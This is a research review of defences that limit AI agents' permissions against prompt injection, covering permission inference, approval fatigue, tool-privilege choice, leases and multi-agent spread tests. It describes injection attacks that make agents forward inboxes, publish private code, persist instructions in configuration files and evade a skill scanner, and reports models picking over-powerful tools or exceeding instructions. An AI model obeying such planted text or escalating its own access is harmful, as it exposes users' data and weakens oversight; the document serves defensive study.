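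People who write rules for their own agents often make them very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Written rules work better for limits that hold in every task, such as a ban on deleting the customer list.

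### Inferring permissions from the task

Software can instead work out a separate grant for each request. MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, starts from OAuth scopes, the named bundles of permissions that online services offer. These form a hierarchy because some scopes contain others. MiniScope assigns penalties and uses an integer program, a standard optimisation method, to choose among the possible grants. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best grant is unique.

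A task may not have a single smallest sufficient grant. Suppose the Publisher could do a task with either read access to the whole reports folder or read and write access to one file. Neither grant contains the other, so the solver's answer depends on the weights someone has assigned to reading and writing.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the policy and a solver check every change to it. The policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

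*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This means the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the account and send a Slack message. This expands the agent's access, so someone has to approve it. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts messages to that recipient, and the restriction takes effect at once. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this deceives the policy model into proposing a tool to send email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver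 can refuse it.

In tests with GPT-4o, an old model, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents still completed ordinary tasks about as well, and only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. But the main tests used an approver that accepted every expansion, as a careless user might. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing in those runs, and the reduction came from the model's choice of rules. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which the model writes from the user's request before any outside content arrives. That policy alone cut the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

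This protection works only if the request has not been tampered with. The Publisher's request is the Planner's task file, so a policy inferred from an infected file would include permission to email the customer list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem with subagents. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if it were a user's message, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks each task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that even a single request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one can obtain too broad a grant. It recommends measuring false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

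### Can a model tell what a coding task needs?

The access needed for a coding task is harder to predict than for an email summary, because an agent often discovers which files matter only after it has started. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software predicts a ceiling on access for the whole task before any text from the repository is available. The main agent later proposes how much access each subagent should get within that ceiling. An injected instruction could influence how the main agent distributes access but could not raise the ceiling.

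AuthBench, a recent benchmark, has models write a least-privilege set of permissions themselves. The consequences of wrong predictions are visible in tests by Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Pincer*. They built synthetic work histories for a software developer and a litigator, and then measured how often different methods granted files that a task needed and files that an attacker wanted. The percentages count only cases where the agent requested the file:

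| Method | Developer: needed | Developer: attacker's | Litigator: needed | Litigator: attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy predicted at the start | 91.3% | 63.5% | 98.1% | 16.0% |
| Model judge with the user's history | 98.1% | 61.9% | 96.2% | 32.6% |
| Pincer | 89.7% | 28.4% | 90.9% | 8.1% |

The predicted policies included most of what the tasks needed but were much worse at leaving out what the tasks did not need, at least for the developer. The developer results used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the litigator results used Muse Spark 1.2, so the gap between them may come from the model rather than the profession.

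Pincer waits until the agent requests a file, then has a separate model decide whether to grant access. The model votes three times and must approve all three times. The first vote uses the user's present and past requests and a record of earlier file access, with every file and folder name replaced by a random code so that an attacker can't win the vote with a misleading name. The second vote also uses the file's contents and the agent's stated reason, and the third uses a policy predicted at the start of the task. Because every grant needs the first vote, text planted in a file can cause a refusal but can't by itself cause a grant.

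Pincer still refused access to about one in ten of the needed files. The simpler methods used about two to five times as many tokens as an agent with no access checks, and Pincer used two to three times as many as the simpler methods. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce Pincer's token use by batching requests and condensing the user's history.

### Approval fatigue

Progent's expansions go to an approver, and if that approver is a person, the protection depends on how carefully they read each request. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's finding, from a March 2026 post about its coding agent Claude Code, that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The post doesn't give the number of users or the period covered. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

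Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a prepared environment, and once per session the software replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

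The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. This is a weaker explanation for the fall over a session, which suggests that each additional prompt makes the next one less useful. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which supports having a person approve a whole step at once.

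Anthropic's alternative is a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or tool results, which keeps most planted text away from it. In Anthropic's March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

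In the August experiment, Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and Rathee and colleagues cite a stress test in which the same system let through most unsafe operations, partly because a harmless-looking script can contain a destructive command. An outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned gives some idea of how much automatic approval helps. Injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. For the newest Claude models, the rate was already only 0.09% without the approver and fell to zero with it.

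### When the agent chooses too much

Even within an approved grant, an agent often has several ways to do a task. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which ones models choose. Each of their 544 scenarios offered six simulated tools that could each complete the task, three ordinary and three with more power than necessary. For instance, an agent could change the manager listed for an employee through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, and a second call worked.

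Six of the 11 models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios when there was still an ordinary one they hadn't tried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 scenarios after one tool failed and in 35 after two failed. An attacker who could make ordinary tools fail might therefore push an agent towards broader access, although the scenarios included no attacker.

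Training against harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% for one small model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. Training models to choose tools carefully worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed the models examples of careful choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on three general tests hardly changed.

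Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models with two cheaper remedies. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors. The other was a label on each tool that stated its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The first four columns give the share of scenarios in which a model used a powerful tool too early, and the last two give the share it completed without any powerful tool:

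| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safe, neither | Safe, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
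| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The first four columns make the remedies look better than they are, because they leave out uses of a powerful tool after all three ordinary tools have failed once, even though a retry would have worked. With labels alone, several models tried every ordinary tool before turning to a powerful one. The instruction had the same effect on Qwen3-8B, which used a powerful tool at some point in 70.4% of scenarios without the instruction and 71.7% with it. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found that prompting helped less after repeated failures.

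Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead typically tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and stopped to report the failure. That was safe but left most tasks unfinished. Labels with irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, so the content of the privilege labels mattered. All these models are behind current ones, which may choose better.

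### Elastic least privilege

The labels come from a larger proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, in which extra access has a price that the agent can see. Nobody has evaluated the full system, and Parkinson and colleagues say how well it works is an open research question. The numbers in their example come from a short simulation with settings they chose for illustration.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
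|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always holds, free of charge | Read issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most its owner lets it request | Read and write code in 50 repositories, and propose changes |
| Ceiling | Combinations it may never hold | All three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, among others |
| Price | Cost per minute of access above the baseline | Depends on power, risk and earlier requests |
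| Budget | Units available to spend | 600, refilled at 5 per minute |
| Lease | The longest it can hold each grant | 60 minutes to read, 20 to write |

The lease lengths follow from weights for power. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, and the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight. The price per minute is

*s* × (sum of *h* × *w* over all extra grants)

Here *w* is a grant's weight and *h* is a penalty for repeated requests, which starts at 1 and fades with time. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties in the Rule of Two and 3 when it has two. A session that has two can never be granted the third.

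Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The baseline already exposes the agent to untrusted text, because anyone can post an issue, so *s* starts at 1.5. At minute 40, the agent requests permission to read the code, which costs 1.5 × 1, or 1.5 units per minute. At minute 46, it has found the fault and requests permission to write. Writing to a public repository is an outside channel, so *s* rises to 3 for both grants. The second request also has a surcharge, which makes its *h* about 1.22:

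3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units per minute

The system accepts a request only if the budget could cover ten minutes at the new rate, which takes 140 units here. The agent finishes at minute 52 and gives up both grants, 14 minutes before the write lease would have expired. It has spent 93 units (6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14). If it had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240.

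This saving assumes that the agent tries to conserve its budget. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction has no reason to do so, and the authors concede that even an ordinary planner "has no inherent reason to conserve its budget". They reply that the system enforces the limits whatever the agent does, withdrawing every extra grant when the budget reaches zero.

The second example tests that reply. An injected instruction in a public issue tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository per minute, and the price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. It obtains eight repositories before the budget can't cover a ninth, and the owner then receives a single request covering 22 more. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight. By then it has held each one for 11 to 18 minutes, plenty of time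 to copy the contents. The ceiling prevents the theft by blocking the agent from publishing anything, and the block remains after the leases end because the session still counts as having read private data.

The reply therefore succeeds for the ceiling but only partly for the budget. A budget limits how much access a deceived agent accumulates and for how long, which helps when an attack needs many resources. It does little to protect a single customer list that an agent can read in a second. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work, or infer from high prices which files are sensitive. The ceiling can hinder legitimate work too, since a task that moves private code to a public repository would need an exception from the owner.

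Prices might still reduce the access an honest agent holds when an injected instruction reaches it. The experiment with labelled tools, the first evidence on this, suggests that agents respond to visible costs but often only delay using more power. The experiment didn't include a budget that runs out, which might change their behaviour more.

The scheme is harder to apply across several agents. Subagents share their parent's budget and history, but an unrelated agent that receives data from a session can't inherit the record of what that session has read. If the company starts the Reader and the Publisher separately, the Publisher's session counts as exposed to untrusted text only if someone has labelled the task file as untrusted. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes reviewing agents together before deployment and defining each agent's reach to include the actions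 of any agent it can influence through files or messages. Under that definition, the Reader's reach already includes sending email, because it can influence the Publisher through the task file.

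## What tests with several agents show

A test of one agent can't reveal that the Reader reaches the customer list through the Publisher. Yet most measurements of leases, including those of PORTICO and CreepScope, come from tests of one agent. Researchers have also attacked whole teams of agents, but their experiments differ so much that the success rates are hard to compare. How far a result applies to the three-agent company depends on how many agents ran, what passed between them, which limit the researchers tested, whether the attacker adapted to it, and how much useful work the agents still did.

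### Limiting tools by role

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. One agent coordinates the others, which retrieve filings, run calculations, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack 50 times each and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all far behind current models, and reported the highest rate of the three. The table groups the attacks by route:

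| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only (baseline) | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filter at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

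Limiting each agent's tools to its role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside that role, but it did not reduce attacks through messages, which stayed at the 31% baseline. Those attacks can do harm using only the tools an agent's role includes, for example by getting the compliance agent to approve a document it should reject.

Signing cut the rate for messages to 2.8%. Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin, and the receiving agent sets unsigned messages aside. Paul and Nandy say the rate fell because injected text can't produce a valid signature. But a deceived agent doesn't need to forge a signature, because its own software signs whatever it writes. If the Reader were deceived, its notes would contain the attacker's request and still carry the Reader's valid signature. The 2.8% therefore probably describes attack messages that arrived without a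 valid signature, and it is a poor estimate for the company's notes.

The figures have other problems. One of the four message attacks crowds the recipient's own instructions out of its context, and Paul and Nandy don't list it among the attacks that signing prevents. If its rate had stayed at the baseline of 28%, the rate for the category could not have fallen below 7%. They also give an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the category figures average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each. It is still credible that role limits fail against messages, because this follows from how such limits work, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

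The attackers refined their attempts against the agents' written instructions, not against the four defences. Signing and filtering made a typical job about 4.7% slower, and the filter's classifier flagged 2.3% of harmless content. Paul and Nandy give no figure for how much of the normal work the agents still completed.

### Agents that can't run the command but still pass it on

The experiments in *AgentWorm* separate the spread of an instruction from the harm it does. They used OpenClaw, whose agents load a configuration file at every start. The attack had to succeed in three stages: the agent saved the instruction in that file, carried out a harmful command after a restart, and passed the instruction on in a later conversation. The experiments covered every combination of five models, three delivery routes (a web page, an installable add-on called a skill, and a direct message) and three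 harmful commands, with 50 trials of each combination and 2,250 in total.

All three stages succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. In 90 further trials with five restarts each, no agent removed the instruction by itself. In 90 chains of up to five hops, the average length was 4.1 hops through web pages, 4.8 through skills and 3.0 through direct messages. Chains through direct messages were shortest because every agent had to write the instruction out again, and it became vaguer each time. Web pages and skills delivered an identical copy from a fixed source. A grant that allowed only approved addresses and skills would probably close those two routes and leave the attacker with direct messages.

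The researchers then tested limits that OpenClaw already offers, using four of the models. One restricts or disables shell commands, and the other is a sandbox that discards all changes to files when the session ends:

| Stage | No limit | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved in the configuration file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful command carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
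| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting shell commands brought the overall success rate to zero, but the agents still saved the instruction and passed it on almost as often as before, because OpenClaw writes files and sends messages through separate tools. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers. A carrier can infect an agent with fewer restrictions, which then runs the command. Even without added limits, Kimi-K2.5 was sometimes a carrier, passing the instruction on in 55% of trials but carrying out the command in only 48%.

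The sandbox stopped the cycle because the instruction never reached the permanent configuration file. The sandbox works like a lease that also erases what its holder wrote, whereas PORTICO's leases leave the holder's files in place. The researchers did not measure useful work, and such a sandbox would also discard changes the user wanted to keep. They tested for spread only in a new conversation, so an agent might still pass the instruction on before its session ends.

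Warnings in the agents' instructions were much less effective. The strongest, which told agents never to change their own files at the request of outsiders, reduced the overall attack success rate from 65% to 37%.

The attack did not adapt to the shell restriction, and all three harmful commands happened to need something the restriction blocked. A separate test on the Hermes framework gives some idea of how much adapting an attack can help. Hermes scans skills when a user installs them, and its scanner blocked the original attacks every time. After the researchers adapted the attacks, all of them passed the scan, and 57% of 60 trials completed the cycle.

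Few operators seem to use these limits. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files found on GitHub, 51 required a login, three restricted commands and none used the sandbox. Published files may not be typical of those in use. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and had loosened the setting.

### One agent reads and another acts

A test on OpenClaw suggests that keeping web access and email in separate agents, as the company does, can help considerably. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) split an email assistant into two agents. The reader opens emails and summarizes them but can't send anything, while the actor can send email but sees only the summary.

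Their attacks came from a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. After filtering and removing duplicates, Cheng and Tsao had 22,899 attacks. They ran all of them against a single agent on GPT-5 mini, and 649, or 2.83%, succeeded. They then tested three defences on those 649:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
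| One agent, summary in fixed fields | 92 | 14.2% |
| Two agents, free-text summary | 2 | 0.3% |
| Two agents, summary in fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

The 100% in the first row results from how the attacks were selected. Models don't always respond to the same text in the same way, so some of the 649 attacks would fail on a second attempt even without a new defence. If each attack worked half the time, repeating the original test would produce about 325 successes, and even a useless defence would seem to halve the rate. Cheng and Tsao's claim that separation is 323 times better than the baseline includes this effect, and measuring its size would require running the single agent on the same attacks again.

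Selection also leaves out the 22,250 attacks that failed against one agent. Some of them might work against two, for instance if the reader agent turned a clumsy request into a clear one. Cheng and Tsao's estimate of a 0.009% success rate against two agents across the full set assumes that none of them would work.

Even so, separation accounts for most of the improvement. A single agent that had to write its summary in fixed fields still failed 92 times on the same attacks, and a drop from 92 to two is far too large to be chance.

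It is less clear why the actor was so safe. It could send email, and it often received the attacker's content, because 63.7% of the summaries in the full set-up still contained injected content and a filter that could have rejected them only recorded them. The actor's safety in those cases therefore depended on the model not acting on the content. Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as structural, meaning that it holds whatever the model does, but this is true only of the reader, which has no email tool.

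The contest entries targeted single agents, so none had to keep working after another agent summarised them. The assistant also only had to summarise email, which doesn't require sending any. The Publisher's job is to follow the task file, so it has much less reason to ignore a request in that file.

### Separate prompts and a shared memory

Software that controls several agents sometimes puts all their information into one prompt. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this arrangement in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini directed two or three robots to put food in a fridge. The attacker placed an instruction where only one robot would observe it. The instruction was to break a mug and an egg.

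When Alice, the first robot in the prompt, observed the instruction, Bob took harmful actions in all five runs, although his own observations did not contain it. When Bob observed it, Alice was never affected. The model chose Alice's action before it reached Bob's observations, so the instruction could spread only to robots later in the prompt. In 13 of the 30 runs with an attack on several robots, the team finished both its own task and the attacker's, so a supervisor who checked only the assigned task would have missed the attack.

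The researchers then gave each robot a separate prompt with only its own observations:

| Alice observes the instruction | One shared prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Bob took a harmful action | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Share of the attacker's goals completed | 90% | 50% |
| Runs in which the team finished its task | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With only five runs per condition, chance alone could produce a drop from three to zero. But the earlier batch with a shared prompt gave five out of five, and in five more runs with separate prompts and three robots, neither of Alice's teammates was affected. Separate prompts did not protect Alice, who still obeyed what she had observed.

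The robots still shared a memory, a list of subtasks and a planning model. As Alice recorded its observations, the memory that Bob received gradually filled with the attacker's content. In three of the five runs, the planning model also gave Bob harmful subtasks, but Bob ignored them and kept to its original task.

Nagaraja and colleagues next tried to get past the separation. Theirs is one of the few studies with an attacker who adapts to the defence. Eleven attempts, each run once, failed to make Bob act, although some kept the attacker's content in the shared memory for most of the run. They ran a twelfth attempt five times. Its content entered the memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four, but Bob broke the egg in only one.

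In that run, Bob had finished his task 13 steps before he broke the egg. A lease that ended with the task would have left him unable to break it. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend stopping a robot as soon as it finishes, but they didn't test this. This was a single run with an old model, but it is the clearest multi-agent example of harm that a lease on actions could have prevented. The lease would not have changed the shared memory.

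### Checks at every handover

If content gathers in whatever agents share, a team can check it each time it moves from one agent to the next. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested this on four agents in a row, all running on GPT-4o-mini with separate instructions and contexts. Wang gave the first agent a false fact, a preference or an instruction and counted how many of 100 runs showed it at each stage:

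| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs affected, no checks | 40 | 47 | 72 | 75 |

The planted content became more common along the chain. It appeared in the first agent's output in 40 runs, and in another 38 it appeared only in a later agent's output. Checking only the first agent's output would have missed nearly half of the 78 affected runs.

With a check at every handover, the planted content reached the final output in none of 100 runs. With an automatic anomaly detector at the same points, it got through in four. Both results are strong, but the check compared each output with a correct one that Wang had recorded before planting anything, and the company has no correct version of tomorrow's market notes to use in the same way.

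In a more realistic check, a model with a clean context reviews the answer. Wang tested this on eight models, but not in the four-agent chain. It reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Even with the ideal check, at least one agent was affected in 60 of the 100 runs. If that agent had been able to send email, it could have done so before its output reached the next check.

A check on the action itself avoids this weakness. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent retrieves documents, another reviews the proposed action, a third carries it out, and a fourth component directs the work. The acting agent needs a signed token valid for one task and one use, and a fixed policy must separately allow the action.

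In one test, the researchers replaced the reviewer with a program that forged approvals and held the key for signing tokens. All the unsafe tasks went ahead without the token and policy checks, and none did with both, even though the program had approved every one. Used alone, the policy check stopped every unsafe task, but the token check stopped none because the program could sign valid tokens. Like the signatures in Paul and Nandy's test, the token showed where an approval came from, but not whether anyone should have given it.

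The policy reliably refused unsafe actions, but it couldn't restore work that the reviewer had wrongly stopped. In another test, a forged approval in a retrieved document led the reviewer to block 49% of legitimate tasks. When another model removed the forged claims first, the team completed 93% of legitimate tasks, up from 51%. After this change, the reviewer approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy refused them.

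These results come from one model, Gemma 4 31B, and 60 tasks. The same researchers wrote the tasks and the policy, so the policy suited the tasks unusually well.

### The tests side by side

The next table compares these tests with four from earlier sections.

| Study | Agents | What passed between them | Limit tested | Attacker adapted to it? | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | 6 | Messages | Tools by role, signatures, filters, monitoring | No | 4.7% slower, completion not measured |
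| *AgentWorm* | Chains of up to 5 hops | Messages, links, skills | Shell restriction, sandbox | No, except on Hermes | Not measured |
| Cheng and Tsao | 2 | Summaries | Separate reading and acting | No | Not measured |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Shared prompt and memory | Separate prompts | Yes | 2 of 5 tasks, 3 of 5 without the limit |
| Wang | 4 | Outputs and shared state | Check at every handover | No | Not measured |
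| Safin and colleagues | 4 | Shared state | Single-use token, fixed policy | Partly, with the signing key | 51% of safe tasks under a document attack, 93% with a filter |
| RTW-A | Several | Files and messages | Taint rules | No | No figures |
| T-Guard | 7 in one arrangement | Messages | Restrictions set by a taint score | None reported | 3.6% of harmless content flagged |
| PORTICO | 1 | Nothing | Leases that end on events | No | 31 of 42 tasks, 42 without endings |
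| CreepScope | 1 | Nothing | Step lease | No | Finished in all 3 runs |

Only the two single-agent rows include leases that end with a step. Among the teams of agents, the single-use token comes closest, but Safin and colleagues didn't test what happens when an attacker tries to reuse one.

### Leases across several agents

No published experiment appears to have measured how far an injected instruction spreads among agents whose access expires or can be revoked, though several studies come close.

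Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran scenarios in which several agents held AgentCap's expiring tokens, and they report that no unauthorised call succeeded. This result concerns calls, not the information agents exchange, which AgentCap allows even when they can't use one another's permissions. An instruction could therefore pass through the whole team, as one did through the carriers in *AgentWorm*, without affecting the result.

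*Optional Traps* (2026) tested revoking access while several agents were working. A group of attacking agents received a fake credential, and any agent that used it lost its own access. Three attackers were cut off 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving the credential. The system refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept working. It also cut off the one legitimate agent, which already had the correct key but used the fake one instead. The attackers were hostile from the start, so the experiment could not show how an injected instruction spreads from one agent to another.

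*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes 16 agents on a computing cluster and a monitor that checks every job they try to launch. The monitor refused all 24 launches that attackers had planted and allowed the other 108. It could also pause all the agents at once. During a pause of about ten seconds, no agent sent a new request to its model, although one earlier request still finished. These results do not show how far the instructions behind the planted launches spread.

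Two other studies control what agents read. Shen and colleagues withheld revoked facts from three agents that shared a memory, but the facts were outdated policies and the agents' own access never changed. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks records when agents write them, retrieve them, move them into shared memory or reuse each other's records. Its experiment compares all these checks with a check at retrieval alone, so it tests where to check records rather than when access should end.

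Wang's list of possible defences includes a time limit after which stored content loses its influence. Wang expected this to have little effect but reports no measurement. *Delegation Without Trust* requires short-lived credentials and quick revocation for teams of agents, but this recommendation is not yet supported by evidence.

### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would test the three-agent company and then a larger team, perhaps 12 agents that share only some folders. Each agent would have its own context and memory, and every call would pass through one monitor. The tools would be simulated and the planted goals harmless.

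Some runs should begin with a planted web page and others with a planted note that appears to come from the Reader. Anthropic reported a 0.41% success rate for attacks on coding agents with Fable 5. At that rate, 200 runs from a web page would probably produce one infection or none. Runs that begin with the note would show what happens at the later hops.

#### Conditions

The team would do the same work under each of these policies:

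| Policy | Access | When it ends | Files already written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad grants | All tools an agent might need | Never | Stay |
| Narrow grants | Only what the task needs | Never | Stay |
| Timed leases | Same as narrow grants | After a fixed time | Stay |
| Step leases | Same as narrow grants | When the step finishes | Stay |
| Step leases with expiring files | Same as narrow grants | When the step finishes | Other agents lose access unless a check renews it |
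| Revocation | Same as narrow grants | A set time after the first infection | Stay in half the runs, withdrawn in the other half |

All the policies with narrow access should grant each permission at the same time, as in PORTICO's comparison, so that they differ only in how permissions end. Comparing step leases with and without expiring files would then show whether it matters more to end an agent's access or to withdraw what it has written.

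Tests of timed leases need to cover several lease lengths. Zha and Wang found that the speed of their worm depended mainly on how often agents woke up for a scheduled turn. If the Planner reads the shared folder every ten minutes, a one-minute lease and a nine-minute lease on the Reader's write access could lead to the same spread.

Leases can also reduce spread simply by stopping work, since an agent can't infect others through notes it never finishes. To detect this, tests should include a condition that interrupts agents as often as the leases do, but at random moments. The results should also include infections per file read and per completed task.

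#### Measures

A single success rate would hide the carriers that *AgentWorm* found. The experiment should therefore record separately whether each agent

- read content that came from the planted text,
- kept the attacker's goal in its memory or output,
- passed the goal to an agent that then adopted it,
- attempted the harmful action, and
- completed it.

Testers could use a model to detect whether an agent has adopted a reworded goal, and people could check a sample of the results. Repeating each run with a clean page would show how often the model flags the goal when nobody planted it.

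Infections that pass between different kinds of agent need to be counted separately, because an average for one kind could miss an outbreak in the whole team. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with a calculated example that uses assumed numbers for two kinds of agent. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but infections passing back and forth between them gave a growth factor of 1.092, just above the threshold of 1. Isolation and limits on persistence lowered it to 0.381.

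Tests should measure useful work by the share of tasks completed, the time they took, and the number of lease renewals and requests to a person. They should also include tasks that need cooperation. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that defences against the spread of injected instructions can make agents worse at working together.

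#### An adaptive attacker

The attacker should know the policy, the length of every lease and the events that end one. Against step leases, the attacker could try to keep a step from finishing, obtain a renewal, or time the instruction to arrive just before an agent receives the access it needs. The attacker could also try to spread the instruction using only the reading and writing that each agent's job requires, and leave the harmful action to an agent whose lease is still valid.

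Tests should give the attacker the same number of attempts to prepare attacks against each policy, including broad grants. Otherwise a policy could look strong only because nobody had tried to get around it. The final test should then run all the prepared attacks, unchanged, on new tasks. Keeping only those that succeeded against broad grants would repeat the selection problem in the OpenClaw test.

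Five runs per condition would be too few, because even if no theft occurred in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. The experiment would need about 200 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in thefts from 20% of runs to 10%. Each run should count as one observation, however many agents it contains, because the results from agents that infect one another aren't independent.
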